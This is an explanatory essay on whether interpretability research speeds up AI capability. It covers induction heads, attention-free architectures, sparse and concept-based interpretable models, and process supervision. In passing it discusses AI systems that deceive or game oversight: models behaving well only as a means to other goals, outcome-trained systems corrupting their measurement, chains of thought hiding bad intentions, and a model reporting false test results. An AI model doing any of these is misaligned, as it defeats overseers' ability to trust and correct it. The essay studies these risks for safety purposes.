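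Suppose a letter mentions "Mrs Pargeter" once, and a page later the word "Mrs" appears again. The next word is probably "Pargeter", even if the name never occurred in the training data. In general, after a sequence A B ... A, a good guess is B. Anthropic's researchers found that transformers learn a pair of heads, in different layers, that make this guess. Treating each word as one token, it works like this:

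1. The first head copies into each token a record of the token before it, so "Pargeter" now carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the other head searches the text for a token with that record.
3. It finds "Pargeter" and makes that word more likely as the next one.

The second head is the induction head. The rule works for any A and B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help.

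They suspected that these heads do much more than repeat names. Language models predict better as a text goes on, and users can teach them a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, just when in-context learning suddenly improved. Changes to the architecture that altered when the heads could form also altered when in-context learning improved. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the researchers called their case circumstantial.

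Later work has extended the causal evidence a little. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With their induction heads switched off, the two smaller models predicted made-up token sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little difference.

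Olsson and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering models would help researchers fix safety problems and anticipate new ones. They also thought in-context learning mattered for safety because it makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to predict. But they had also given a precise account of something transformers do well, which designers of competing architectures could use as a specification.

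### Turning the finding into a design

Those designers wanted to avoid attention's main drawback, the amount of computation it requires. Because attention compares each token with every earlier one, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 65,536 tokens is 32 times as long as one of 2,048 tokens, but needs about 1,024 times as many comparisons. Near-linear growth means that computation grows as N log N, where N is the number of tokens. At that rate, the longer text would need only about 47 times as much computation.

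State-space models offer that kind of saving. They keep a running summary of the text and update it with each token:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the current input, xᵢ is the summary, yᵢ is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The summary stays the same size however long the text gets, so the model never has to go back through earlier tokens. But if a name didn't make it into the summary, the model can't recover it.

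State-space models were worse than transformers at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, set out to find which abilities they lacked. They used two toy tests, citing the claim by Olsson and colleagues that variants of these tasks account for most in-context learning. In the induction test, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier on. Associative recall is a little harder because there are several pairs to remember. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, the model should answer 2. These are the percentages that small two-layer networks got right:

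| Design | Induction test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (state-space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (state-space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

H3 passes because Fu and colleagues designed it to. It combines two state-space models and multiplies their outputs by other signals computed from the input. One model stores only the last few tokens, because its matrix A shifts everything in memory along by one place, so [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b]. The other can hold information for the whole text.

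In the example above, when "2" arrives, the short memory shows that the token before it was "a". A multiplication then acts as a gate and lets "2" into the long memory. When "a" appears again at the end, a second multiplication lets the stored "2" out. The result is much like an induction head's, but the mechanism is different.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised this design by replacing the state-space models with long convolutions, which are weighted sums of earlier inputs where each weight depends on how far back the input lies. Hyena alternates these convolutions with gates like those in H3. Poli and colleagues say they grounded their tests in recent interpretability research, and they made the recall test harder by using longer sequences and larger vocabularies. On sequences of about 131,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 30, a two-layer Hyena network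 reached 97.2% accuracy.

### Results on real text

The usual measure of a language model is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. OpenWebText and the Pile are large collections of text.

| Model and measure | New design | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| H3, 125 million parameters, perplexity on OpenWebText | 21.0 | 20.6 |
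| H3 with two attention layers, same size and test | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| H3 with two attention layers, 2.7 billion parameters, perplexity on the Pile | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| H3 with two attention layers, 1.3 billion parameters, tokens written per second after a 1,536-token prompt | 1,240 | 520 |
| Hyena, 355 million parameters, perplexity on the Pile | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Training operations for that Hyena run, in units of 10¹⁹ | 3.93 | 4.77 |

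Poli and colleagues put the reduction in training compute at 20%, although the totals in the table come closer to 18%. There was almost no reduction at about 125 million parameters. A Hyena layer ran twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but it was slower on short sequences. These were good results for academic teams, but the models were far smaller than the frontier models of the time, such as GPT-3, which was released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters.

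The H3 paper also helps show how much credit interpretability deserves. On OpenWebText, the older Gated State Spaces design had a perplexity of 24.0, so H3's 21.0 was a large improvement. But with two attention layers added to each, H3's advantage shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2 (19.6 against 19.8), presumably because the attention layers could do the recall that the older design lacked. Some of the speed also came from work unrelated to induction heads, since Fu and colleagues developed a method called FlashConv to run the calculation efficiently on graphics chips.

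A year after H3, researchers from the same Stanford group, including some of Hyena's designers, found that neither design had solved recall. For *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models on the same data and compared their errors token by token. Tokens that a model could predict by recalling a fairly rare pair of tokens from earlier in the text made up only 6.4% of the Pile, but they accounted for 82% of the average gap in quality between attention and more efficient alternatives. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

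The toy test had been too easy because it required only one recall per sequence, always at the same position, with a small vocabulary. Real text requires many recalls at once over varying distances, which convolutions handle badly because their weights are fixed by distance. Arora and colleagues proved that the width a convolutional network needs for this harder task grows with the length of the text, while the width attention needs does not. They addressed this by letting a few layers adjust to the input. Their best hybrid closed 97.4% of the gap to attention and still used less compute than attention on long texts.

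H3 also shows that a correct but incomplete interpretability finding can mislead designers. The induction-head account of recall was accurate, and H3 performed almost perfectly on the test based on it, but designers who optimised for that test still missed most of what attention was doing for recall in ordinary text.

### What survived in later models

The best-known successor is Mamba, a state-space model that Gu and Dao (2023) presented in *Mamba*, published the same month as *Zoology*. Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena. Mamba recomputes some of its matrices for each token, so it can store a name and ignore the filler around it. Gu and Dao motivated this change with two toy tasks, one of them the induction test, and built Mamba's basic block by merging H3's with a standard part of the transformer. They report that a 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched transformers twice its size and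 produced text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

So research on induction heads did influence Mamba, but Mamba did not keep H3's own solution. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, describes H3 as the most successful attempt to make a state-space model respond to content while keeping its rules the same for every token. Mamba dropped that restriction a year later, but kept the general layout of H3's block and the practice of testing for recall.

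The hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 mix attention with layers that need less compute. In some hybrids these are Mamba-type layers, which derive partly from H3, but that is weak grounds for crediting interpretability with the hybrid design. Hybrids of attention and state-space layers existed before Fu and colleagues made theirs, and they cite one for comparison. State-space models came out of signal processing and control theory, and convolutions and gates were in use long before anyone had described an induction head.

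Even the recall test is older than the interpretability finding. Fu and colleagues credit it to a 2016 paper, and Arora and colleagues trace the study of associative recall back to 1969. Arora and colleagues also found the weakness in H3 and Hyena by sorting the models' errors, without examining their internals. Interpretability mainly gave designers a reason to believe that this toy test mattered for language. That probably helped them choose where to look, but it was a small part of what went into a working hybrid.

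### The dispute over publishing

H3 gave people who worried that safety research might speed up AI their first concrete example. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two papers, predicted that neither would bring advanced AI much closer and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Even so, the example made the post's author take the downsides of publishing more seriously. The post argued that if understanding a system helps people improve it, the reasons for keeping interpretability research private grow stronger as the research gets better. But it also called interpretability probably crucial for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and left the question of publishing open.

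Nate Soares had taken a firmer position in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supports interpretability research and thinks it is some of the best incremental work that many people can do. He proposed a network of researchers from different organisations who would share findings freely with one another and commit not to use them to advance the frontier. Findings that could make the best systems significantly more capable would stay inside the network.

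Soares conceded that secrecy has costs. He guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to findings that would seriously improve capabilities, and that the field needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that a field successful enough to make a strategic difference would come across such findings before it solved the safety problem, and would have to go private before then. He also thought that people who want AI research kept private should start with capability research that is published openly, long before they get to interpretability.

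Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two safety researchers who took up the question partly because of H3, rejected any general rule. They argued that whether to publish a finding depends on how much it helps alignment compared with capability. They recommended showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. The advice is sensible but hard to follow in H3's case, because Anthropic's researchers would have had to foresee, when they published their work on induction heads, that designers of attention-free networks would turn the finding into a test.

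Others thought there was little to worry about. A commenter on the case study said that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but he knew of none that had led to real gains, let alone gains that persisted as models grew. This fits a broader pattern in machine learning, where larger networks and more data usually improve performance more than structure designed by hand. Attention is an exception, as are skip connections, which carry signals past a layer. The commenter accepted that we can learn little from each case because so few advances last, and that a single lasting one could have a very large effect.

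Another commenter there thought that serious barriers to publishing would be toxic to a young academic field, and that this outweighed some help to capability research. A commenter on Soares's post argued that software gets better when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it, so interpretability tools that stay inside a closed group may never become good. This commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if, in return, everyone could easily look inside their models and did so. If later progress didn't slow to make up any of those six months, the tools would have to be worth more than six months of preparation. That is the right comparison to make, though nobody has measured it.

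### Few gains on either side

In response to the defence that interpretability has hardly helped capability, one critic wrote on the case-study page that it "leads to just as few improvements to model alignment", and that far more papers had used interpretability for capability than for alignment. If so, the lack of capability gains doesn't show that interpretability helps alignment more than capability. It may only mean that the field had not yet achieved much.

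The only new alignment method from interpretability that the critic knew of was activation addition, which steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activations as it runs. Other commenters added two more. One was inference-time intervention, a similar technique that one commenter said grew out of research on a network trained to play the board game Othello. The other was a method for locating where a model stores a fact and then editing it. All three methods change what a model does, which is some progress towards control. But one of the field's defenders agreed that the field's existing work had done nothing particularly impressive for safety.

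The critic was therefore roughly right about the record at the time, but the conclusion that the field does net harm is harder to support. It depends on the claim that alignment is harder than capability and has fewer people working on it, so any new insight will mostly benefit capability. Another commenter objected that this does not necessarily follow. If there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add little, while a first workable way to align them would be very valuable. Counting papers also gives a small efficiency gain the same weight as a method for detecting deception.

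The balance has shifted somewhat since 2023. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They discuss editing knowledge, steering behaviour and monitoring internal states as safety applications, so there are now more uses to cite. But they also write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

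Barez and colleagues include malicious exploitation among the field's risks, since knowing how a model works can also help people get around its safeguards. This is a reason for developers to be careful about which models they release and with what protections. It is a weaker reason to restrict the research itself, because defenders need the same knowledge to find and fix weaknesses. Soares's worry about capability, by contrast, would remain even if every developer released its models carefully.

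### How much faster, and for which systems

H3 and Hyena bear mainly on two of the five questions: how much an advance speeds up dangerous abilities and whether it replaces opaque systems. The case is fairly reassuring on speed. Research on alternatives to attention that need less compute was well under way before Anthropic's induction-head paper, a suitable recall test already existed, and the first designs that used the paper's finding fell short on real text. Someone would probably have reached something like Mamba without the paper. It is impossible to say how much later, but a delay of years seems unlikely.

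This may not hold for the next finding. Most past improvements came from trying changes and keeping what worked, and a commenter on Soares's post relayed an argument that this becomes more expensive as models grow. If so, researchers would have more reason to look inside existing models for ideas before paying for a large training run. Interpretability has also improved since 2022, and a more complete account of what a transformer does would give designers more to copy. Engineers can also use a model's internals directly in training, without designing a new architecture.

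H3 counts against the optimistic view that such research will replace opaque systems with interpretable ones. Another commenter on Soares's post expected capability advances based on interpretability to be interpretable themselves, but H3 shows why that doesn't follow. Fu and colleagues could write out by hand a set of weights with which an H3 layer solves the recall task, so they knew what the layer was able to do. But in a real language model, training sets the weights, and they need not match the handwritten ones. Somebody would still have to study the trained model to find out how it recalls a name.

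Researchers may even lose some of their existing understanding when they move away from transformers. They learnt to recognise induction heads by looking at which earlier tokens an attention head gives weight to, and they would have to check whether anything similar holds in a network built from different parts. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. With H3 and Hyena, researchers used knowledge about one opaque system to build another, and a developer could adopt the more efficient layers without trying to interpret the model.

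## Language models built to be interpretable

Some researchers restrict a network's structure before training to make it readable, which was not the aim of H3 or Hyena. Whether developers would adopt such networks in place of opaque ones depends largely on how much less capable and more expensive the restriction makes them. Two recent designs differ enormously in the size of these drawbacks, mainly because they make very different amounts of the computation readable.

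### Networks with most of their weights at zero

In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero. Training tends to spread each concept over many units and involve each unit in many concepts, so studying the units one at a time reveals little. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by removing most of the connections. In the sparsest models they trained at OpenAI, about 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero.

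Training starts with a dense network. After each adjustment, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and it gradually keeps fewer weights over the first half of training. A concept spread over many units would need more connections than the network has left, so training tends to concentrate each concept in a few units.

These models learned to predict Python code. To study how, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it when every other unit was fixed at its average value, so that it carried no information about the text. Those units and the connections between them form a circuit.

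One task is to close a piece of quoted text. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one unit responds to an opening mark of either kind. Another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second unit's value from there to the current position.
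3. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

The circuit has 12 nodes (units and the points where they read and write) and 9 connections, and it does the task almost perfectly with everything else frozen. Switching off only the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance.

A second circuit shows that such an explanation can predict a model's mistakes. To close a list, the model has to detect whether it is nested inside another list and so needs two closing brackets instead of one. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier text and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Anyone who knows this can predict two mistakes. A very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it with a single bracket, and a stray open bracket in a comment should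 raise the average and produce one bracket too many. Gao and colleagues confirmed both. The long-list fault is trivial, but they worked it out from the mechanism, and it also appeared in dense models of similar ability, which nobody could interpret.

The trade-off between ability and readability is measurable. When a sparse and a dense model predict code equally well, the sparse model's circuits are about 16 times smaller. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits further but makes the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions.

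But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying large solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered at random break up the blocks. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise. Gao and colleagues expect better software to recover some of the loss, but they argue that even purpose-built chips could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, and they say that training frontier models this way will be infeasible. They have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

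Even these small models are only partly understood. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and explained each by hand with about a day's work. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the network, of which the task uses 9, so someone might have found the circuit without knowing what to look for. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have found that circuit the same way. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It is unknown whether any of this carries over to harder tasks. Gao and colleagues admit that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

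### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in June 2026, describes a much cheaper design. The company left the transformer mostly unchanged and inserted a readable layer just before the output. The resulting model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters.

1. Before training, an automated system compiled a library of 33,732 concepts, such as "Risk and Danger", and labelled about 11 billion short passages with the concepts they contain.
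2. For each position in a text, the transformer produces 4,096 numbers that summarise what it has computed. An ordinary model passes these straight to the output step.
3. Steerling first splits them into parts that add up to the original. One part comes from the named concepts, one from 101,196 unnamed concepts that form during training, and whatever is left over is the remainder.
4. The output step only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. The score of each candidate word is therefore a sum of contributions from individual concepts, plus one from the remainder.

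Suppose the model has to complete "Alice likes ice ..." and gives "cream" a score of 5.0 (the numbers are invented). The concept "Dessert" might contribute 2.4, other named concepts 0.2, the unnamed concepts 1.9 and the remainder 0.5. If an engineer removes "Dessert" at this layer, the score falls by exactly 2.4, to 2.6. The engineer would have to estimate this effect for a concept recovered from a finished network.

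This arrangement is useful only if the concepts mean something, so training adds penalties for detecting the wrong concepts, for overlap between named and unnamed ones, and for a large remainder. Guide Labs also asked people whether the library's labels made sense. Eight raters saw the words typical of each concept, for only 34 concepts, and scored possible labels out of 5. The automatic labels averaged 3.98, labels written by other people averaged 3.50, and decoys averaged 2.72 or less. In an earlier round with 100 concepts, 17% of the responses described the word lists as incoherent or noisy.

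### How much ability it costs

Training Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10²² operations. The main stage ran on 320 graphics chips for three weeks. Guide Labs compares Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven standard tests. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
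|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The company says Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers' average, although they used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is roughly right for the average, but Steerling leads the two oldest models only because of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during a final training stage to which the company added a good deal of mathematics. Without that test, Steerling comes last. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. All of the models were also far from the frontier in 2026.

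A fairer test is to train the same network with and without the layer. Guide Labs did this with two kinds of small model and concluded that interpretability reduces performance by a small, fixed amount that does not grow with scale. The conclusion may be right, but it rests on a long extrapolation. The largest of the small runs used about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling used about 250 times as many, and there is no matching model without the layer to compare it with. The concept layer also makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling. The smallest interpretable models are therefore at a disadvantage that shrinks as they grow, and the company accepts that this probably exaggerates how fast they improve.

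One of its experiments did find that fuller interpretability reduced accuracy. Guide Labs removed the remainder from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, so that every prediction had to go through a concept. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a passage, ended at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and the company decided to keep the remainder.

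### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Barez and colleagues, whose survey lists weight-sparse training among several ways to design for interpretability, warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Guide Labs claims the reverse for its own design. It measured four properties in its small models and fitted each to the formula

m(C) = e ± A × C^(−β)

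where m is the measure, C is the training computation, e is the value that the measure approaches with unlimited computation, and A and β are constants fitted to the data. All four improved with scale. The company then used the curves to predict Steerling's values.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
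| Share of each prediction that goes through concepts | Higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's label and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (August 2026) separated the effect of model size from that of data. Larger models detected concepts better and kept named and unnamed concepts further apart. More data brought the words that a concept promotes closer to its label. Size and data together explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for computation alone.

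A developer could use such curves to plan an interpretable model, which is new. But the figures come from Guide Labs, which has an obvious interest in good results, and no independent test seems to have appeared. The curves also cover only properties the model was designed to have, and training directly rewards most of them.

There are signs that training can also weaken these properties. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts stayed low for most of Steerling's main training run but rose sharply in the last third, and Guide Labs modified a penalty to bring it back down. In a smaller trial, the company compared two ways of training the named concepts. The match between labels and words reached about 3.7 when the model continued to receive the correct labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when it had to rely increasingly on its own guesses about which concepts were present. So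 even ordinary training on text can weaken the link between a concept and its name. Steerling's training stops at supervised fine-tuning, where a model copies worked examples, so nobody has yet seen how reinforcement learning would affect its concepts.

### What the measures leave out

Steerling's score of 0.876 measures the share of each prediction that goes through concepts, but it counts named and unnamed concepts together. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and people would have to work out what the unnamed ones mean, as they do with an ordinary network. A model that sent 80% of each prediction through named concepts and 7.6% through unnamed ones would get the same score as a model with those figures reversed, although the first would be far easier to understand.

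Steerling's three parts always add up to the transformer's original numbers, however poor the concepts are, because the third part is whatever the first two miss. The decomposition is informative only if the named part is large and its labels are accurate. Guide Labs describes a concept whose label is inaccurate: it is called "sports" but also carries information about gender. A reader would see correctly how much the concept contributed but misunderstand why.

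More seriously, the readable layer covers only the last step. The 32 transformer layers below it determine which concepts are active, and they are as opaque as in any other model. Steerling's points therefore come from these opaque layers, whereas the points in the doctor's score come from known facts about the patient. Guide Labs acknowledges this and does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

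In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These describe the passage's topic, which is already fairly clear from the text, but they don't show whether the advice is honest. Most concepts in the library describe topics. A concept for deception learnt from labelled text would probably be active when the model writes a spy story, but might well stay inactive when the model reports a false test result in dry technical language.

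An engineer can partly control what the model writes by adding a concept to its internal state. At the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts tested had no effect at any strength. After extra training on steering, steered text scored 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the chosen concept and 1.06 for quality. The earlier version scored 0.91 and 1.59 when the prompt asked for the concept. Steering therefore expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was noticeably worse.

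### Scientist AI and Cognitive Emulation

Both of these designs still do what ordinary language models do. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, wants to change what developers build as well as how people interpret it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

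Language models learn from what people write and approve of, so they may repeat what people say or like to hear. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people say what they do. If a company calls its reactor safe, the system would look for an explanation of that claim and treat whether the reactor is safe as a separate question. Bengio and his colleagues also suggested using the system as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if the probability was too high.

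Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. As of October 2026, the idea is still a research programme, and none of the leading AI models works this way. The case for its safety depends on a very capable predictor having no goals of its own and on people not turning it into an agent. Neither claim has been tested at high levels of ability. The second looks doubtful, because a short program could repeatedly query the system for the action most likely to achieve some goal and carry out that action.

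Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the London company Conjecture made an earlier proposal, Cognitive Emulation, in 2023. They wanted developers to build systems that reason in human-like steps, with limits on their abilities known in advance, and to use opaque models as little as possible. They described what such a system should be like but gave little detail on how to build one.

### Would anyone use them?

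The main objection to all of these proposals is that no one might adopt them in place of opaque models, while developers of opaque models can still borrow whatever is useful from them.

A competitor could easily copy the training savings Guide Labs reports for Steerling and leave out the concept layer. Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words and writes small blocks of text at once. Guide Labs says its version of this method costs half as much to train as the closest earlier one, and the company's comparison models show that the method works without the concept layer. Steerling's users could also discard the layer. The layer's parts add up to the original numbers, so the model would write the same text without it unless somebody was steering.

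Weight-sparse networks carry much less of this risk because sparsity makes a model at least 100 times as expensive, so an ordinary developer gains little from it. They therefore do little to speed up the development of dangerous abilities, but they are also too expensive to replace the systems that have those abilities.

One reply to the objection is that the overhead is falling. If the concept library stays the same size, Steerling's extra layer would make up less than 1% of a frontier model. But a larger model contains more knowledge, and a fixed library would presumably cover a smaller share of it. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, which would raise the overhead again. A frontier developer would also have to label its training data and check that the concepts survive reinforcement learning.

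Another reply is that some customers need explanations. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. A list of topics that contributed to a model's sentence would hardly meet that requirement, and lenders already have simple scoring models that can. Still, banks and hospitals could pay for better interpretable models before these can compete in the wider market, much as subsidies sustained solar power while it was too expensive. That would help most if the designs eventually spread to general-purpose agents, which pose most of the catastrophic risk and which no similar rule yet requires to be explainable.

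The most convincing reply is that researchers can use a small interpretable model to study a large opaque one, without anyone having to deploy the interpretable model. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal activations into the other's. When they changed a sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single closing mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

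These networks had only four layers, and the approach assumes that sparse and dense models solve problems in similar ways. Some evidence supports this, since both kinds do poorly on the same tokens and shared the weakness with long lists. Gao and colleagues suggest building a sparse partner for only a narrow part of a frontier model's behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would save much computation. They would also like a series of readable models that reaches the level of GPT-3. Without large gains in efficiency, a sparse GPT-3 would need as much computation as some of the largest training runs of recent years, and a laboratory would have to use that much computation on a model it could not sell.

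## Language-model agents that reason in readable text

An agent that reasons in plain English has a commercial advantage that a sparse network lacks, because writing out the steps helps it do its task. In 2023 such an agent was usually an ordinary language model inside a simple program. The program prompted the model to write a plan and then to carry out the first step, gave it the result, and prompted it for the next step. The prompts and replies were all in English. Christiano argued that year that this was an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. His argument relied on predictions about how the technology would develop, most of which can now be checked.

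### Christiano's forecast

Suppose a company wants an AI system to run its purchasing. It could train one large network end to end, adjusting the whole system at once to improve a final score, such as money saved. Or it could have a modest language model do a series of jobs that people understand, such as listing suppliers, comparing quotes and drafting an order, and pass the results from one job to the next in writing.

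Christiano preferred the second kind of system, mainly because it reaches a given level of ability with weaker individual models. He was worried about models that behave well in training only as a means to some other goal. He thought this danger grows with the complexity of whatever is optimised as a single unit, so it shrinks as a system relies more on connections that people designed. Weaker models that exchange readable messages would also be easier to follow, and people could intervene at each exchange.

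Christiano also expected such agents to cheat less. AutoGPT, a popular 2023 program that let a language model pursue a goal by itself, took steps that a person would probably approve of, given the goal. Nobody had to turn the goal into a number for the system to maximise, so it had no number to inflate by cheating. He thought agents could become about as useful as people before that kind of cheating became serious.

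All of this compares systems of equal ability, and Christiano still discouraged people from speeding agents up for the sake of safety.

### Supervising the process

A year earlier, Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) had made a more general case for building AI this way. Ought was a non-profit that wanted to use machine learning to support careful reasoning. One of its examples was a person wondering whether to take iron supplements. A developer could train a network to map such questions straight to answers and reward the answers that score well, which Ought calls supervising outcomes. The alternative is to supervise the process. The system clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discards the weak ones and summarises the rest. People judge whether each step is the right thing to do, and they can train a separate model for each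 step.

Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work for the same sort of reason. They had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but they understood its modules and deployment plan.

Ought argued that supervising the process makes AI useful for questions whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years. It also argued that process supervision removes the incentive to game the measure of success. A system trained on outcomes learns to produce high scores, and if it becomes capable enough, corrupting the measurement may be easier than doing the job. Ought called process supervision "safety by construction" because people would know what each component was for and why it should do that job well.

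Ought acknowledged a weakness in the plan. Anyone who has a system of meaningful parts can measure the overall result and then adjust all the parts together to improve it. This raises the score, but the parts gradually stop doing the jobs people gave them, and soon nobody can interpret them separately. Ought called outcome-based optimisation an attractor for this reason. Computer vision and language processing had already moved in that direction, and Ought thought OpenAI and DeepMind were better equipped for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting judgements about process.

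In an early, encouraging result from mathematics, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a reward model, a network that scores another model's output, was much more reliable when trained on judgements of each step than when trained only on final answers. OpenAI hoped for a method that was "both more performant and more aligned", but did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics. The safety proposal has continued in other forms. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces it to Ought and Christiano and records a newer name, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Under that scheme, training rewards a system only for its next step, and the judge who approves the step considers the longer term.

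### The objection under the post

One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that agents would stay readable. The commenter said that AutoGPT did not really work, and knew of hardly any task where splitting the work into sub-tasks beat a well-written prompt. They thought the quickest route to capable agents was probably more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which would produce systems that are very hard to audit. They also predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved, and that models would start doing the same reasoning internally.

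Christiano replied that models do much better when they can think for a while, and that they had learnt to think this way almost entirely by copying people's written reasoning. He offered to bet that the gaps would widen between a model's immediate answers, its answers after a chain of thought, and its answers with tools. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than training on people's ratings had made.

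Another commenter took a middle view, arguing that structure could help. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing code, depended on several separate components, and its designers had shown that removing them made it worse. But the commenter agreed that end-to-end training could in principle do better, and thought its cost was the main thing holding it back.

### Long chains of thought, trained by outcome

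OpenAI was already getting results that would settle much of this. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first experiments to convince him the company could scale up reasoning models took place in mid-2023. These models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. He remembers spending that night at the office, thinking about the prospect of machines smarter than people.

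Christiano expected written reasoning to become central, and in reasoning models it has. But developers train these models largely by scoring their results, as his critic expected. The text starts as an imitation of human reasoning, and training then changes it in whatever way raises the score.

OpenAI has a safety reason for not scoring a model's chain of thought during training. According to Pachocki, if training optimises only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its chain of thought, so overseers can learn something by reading it. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users partly to avoid pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it.

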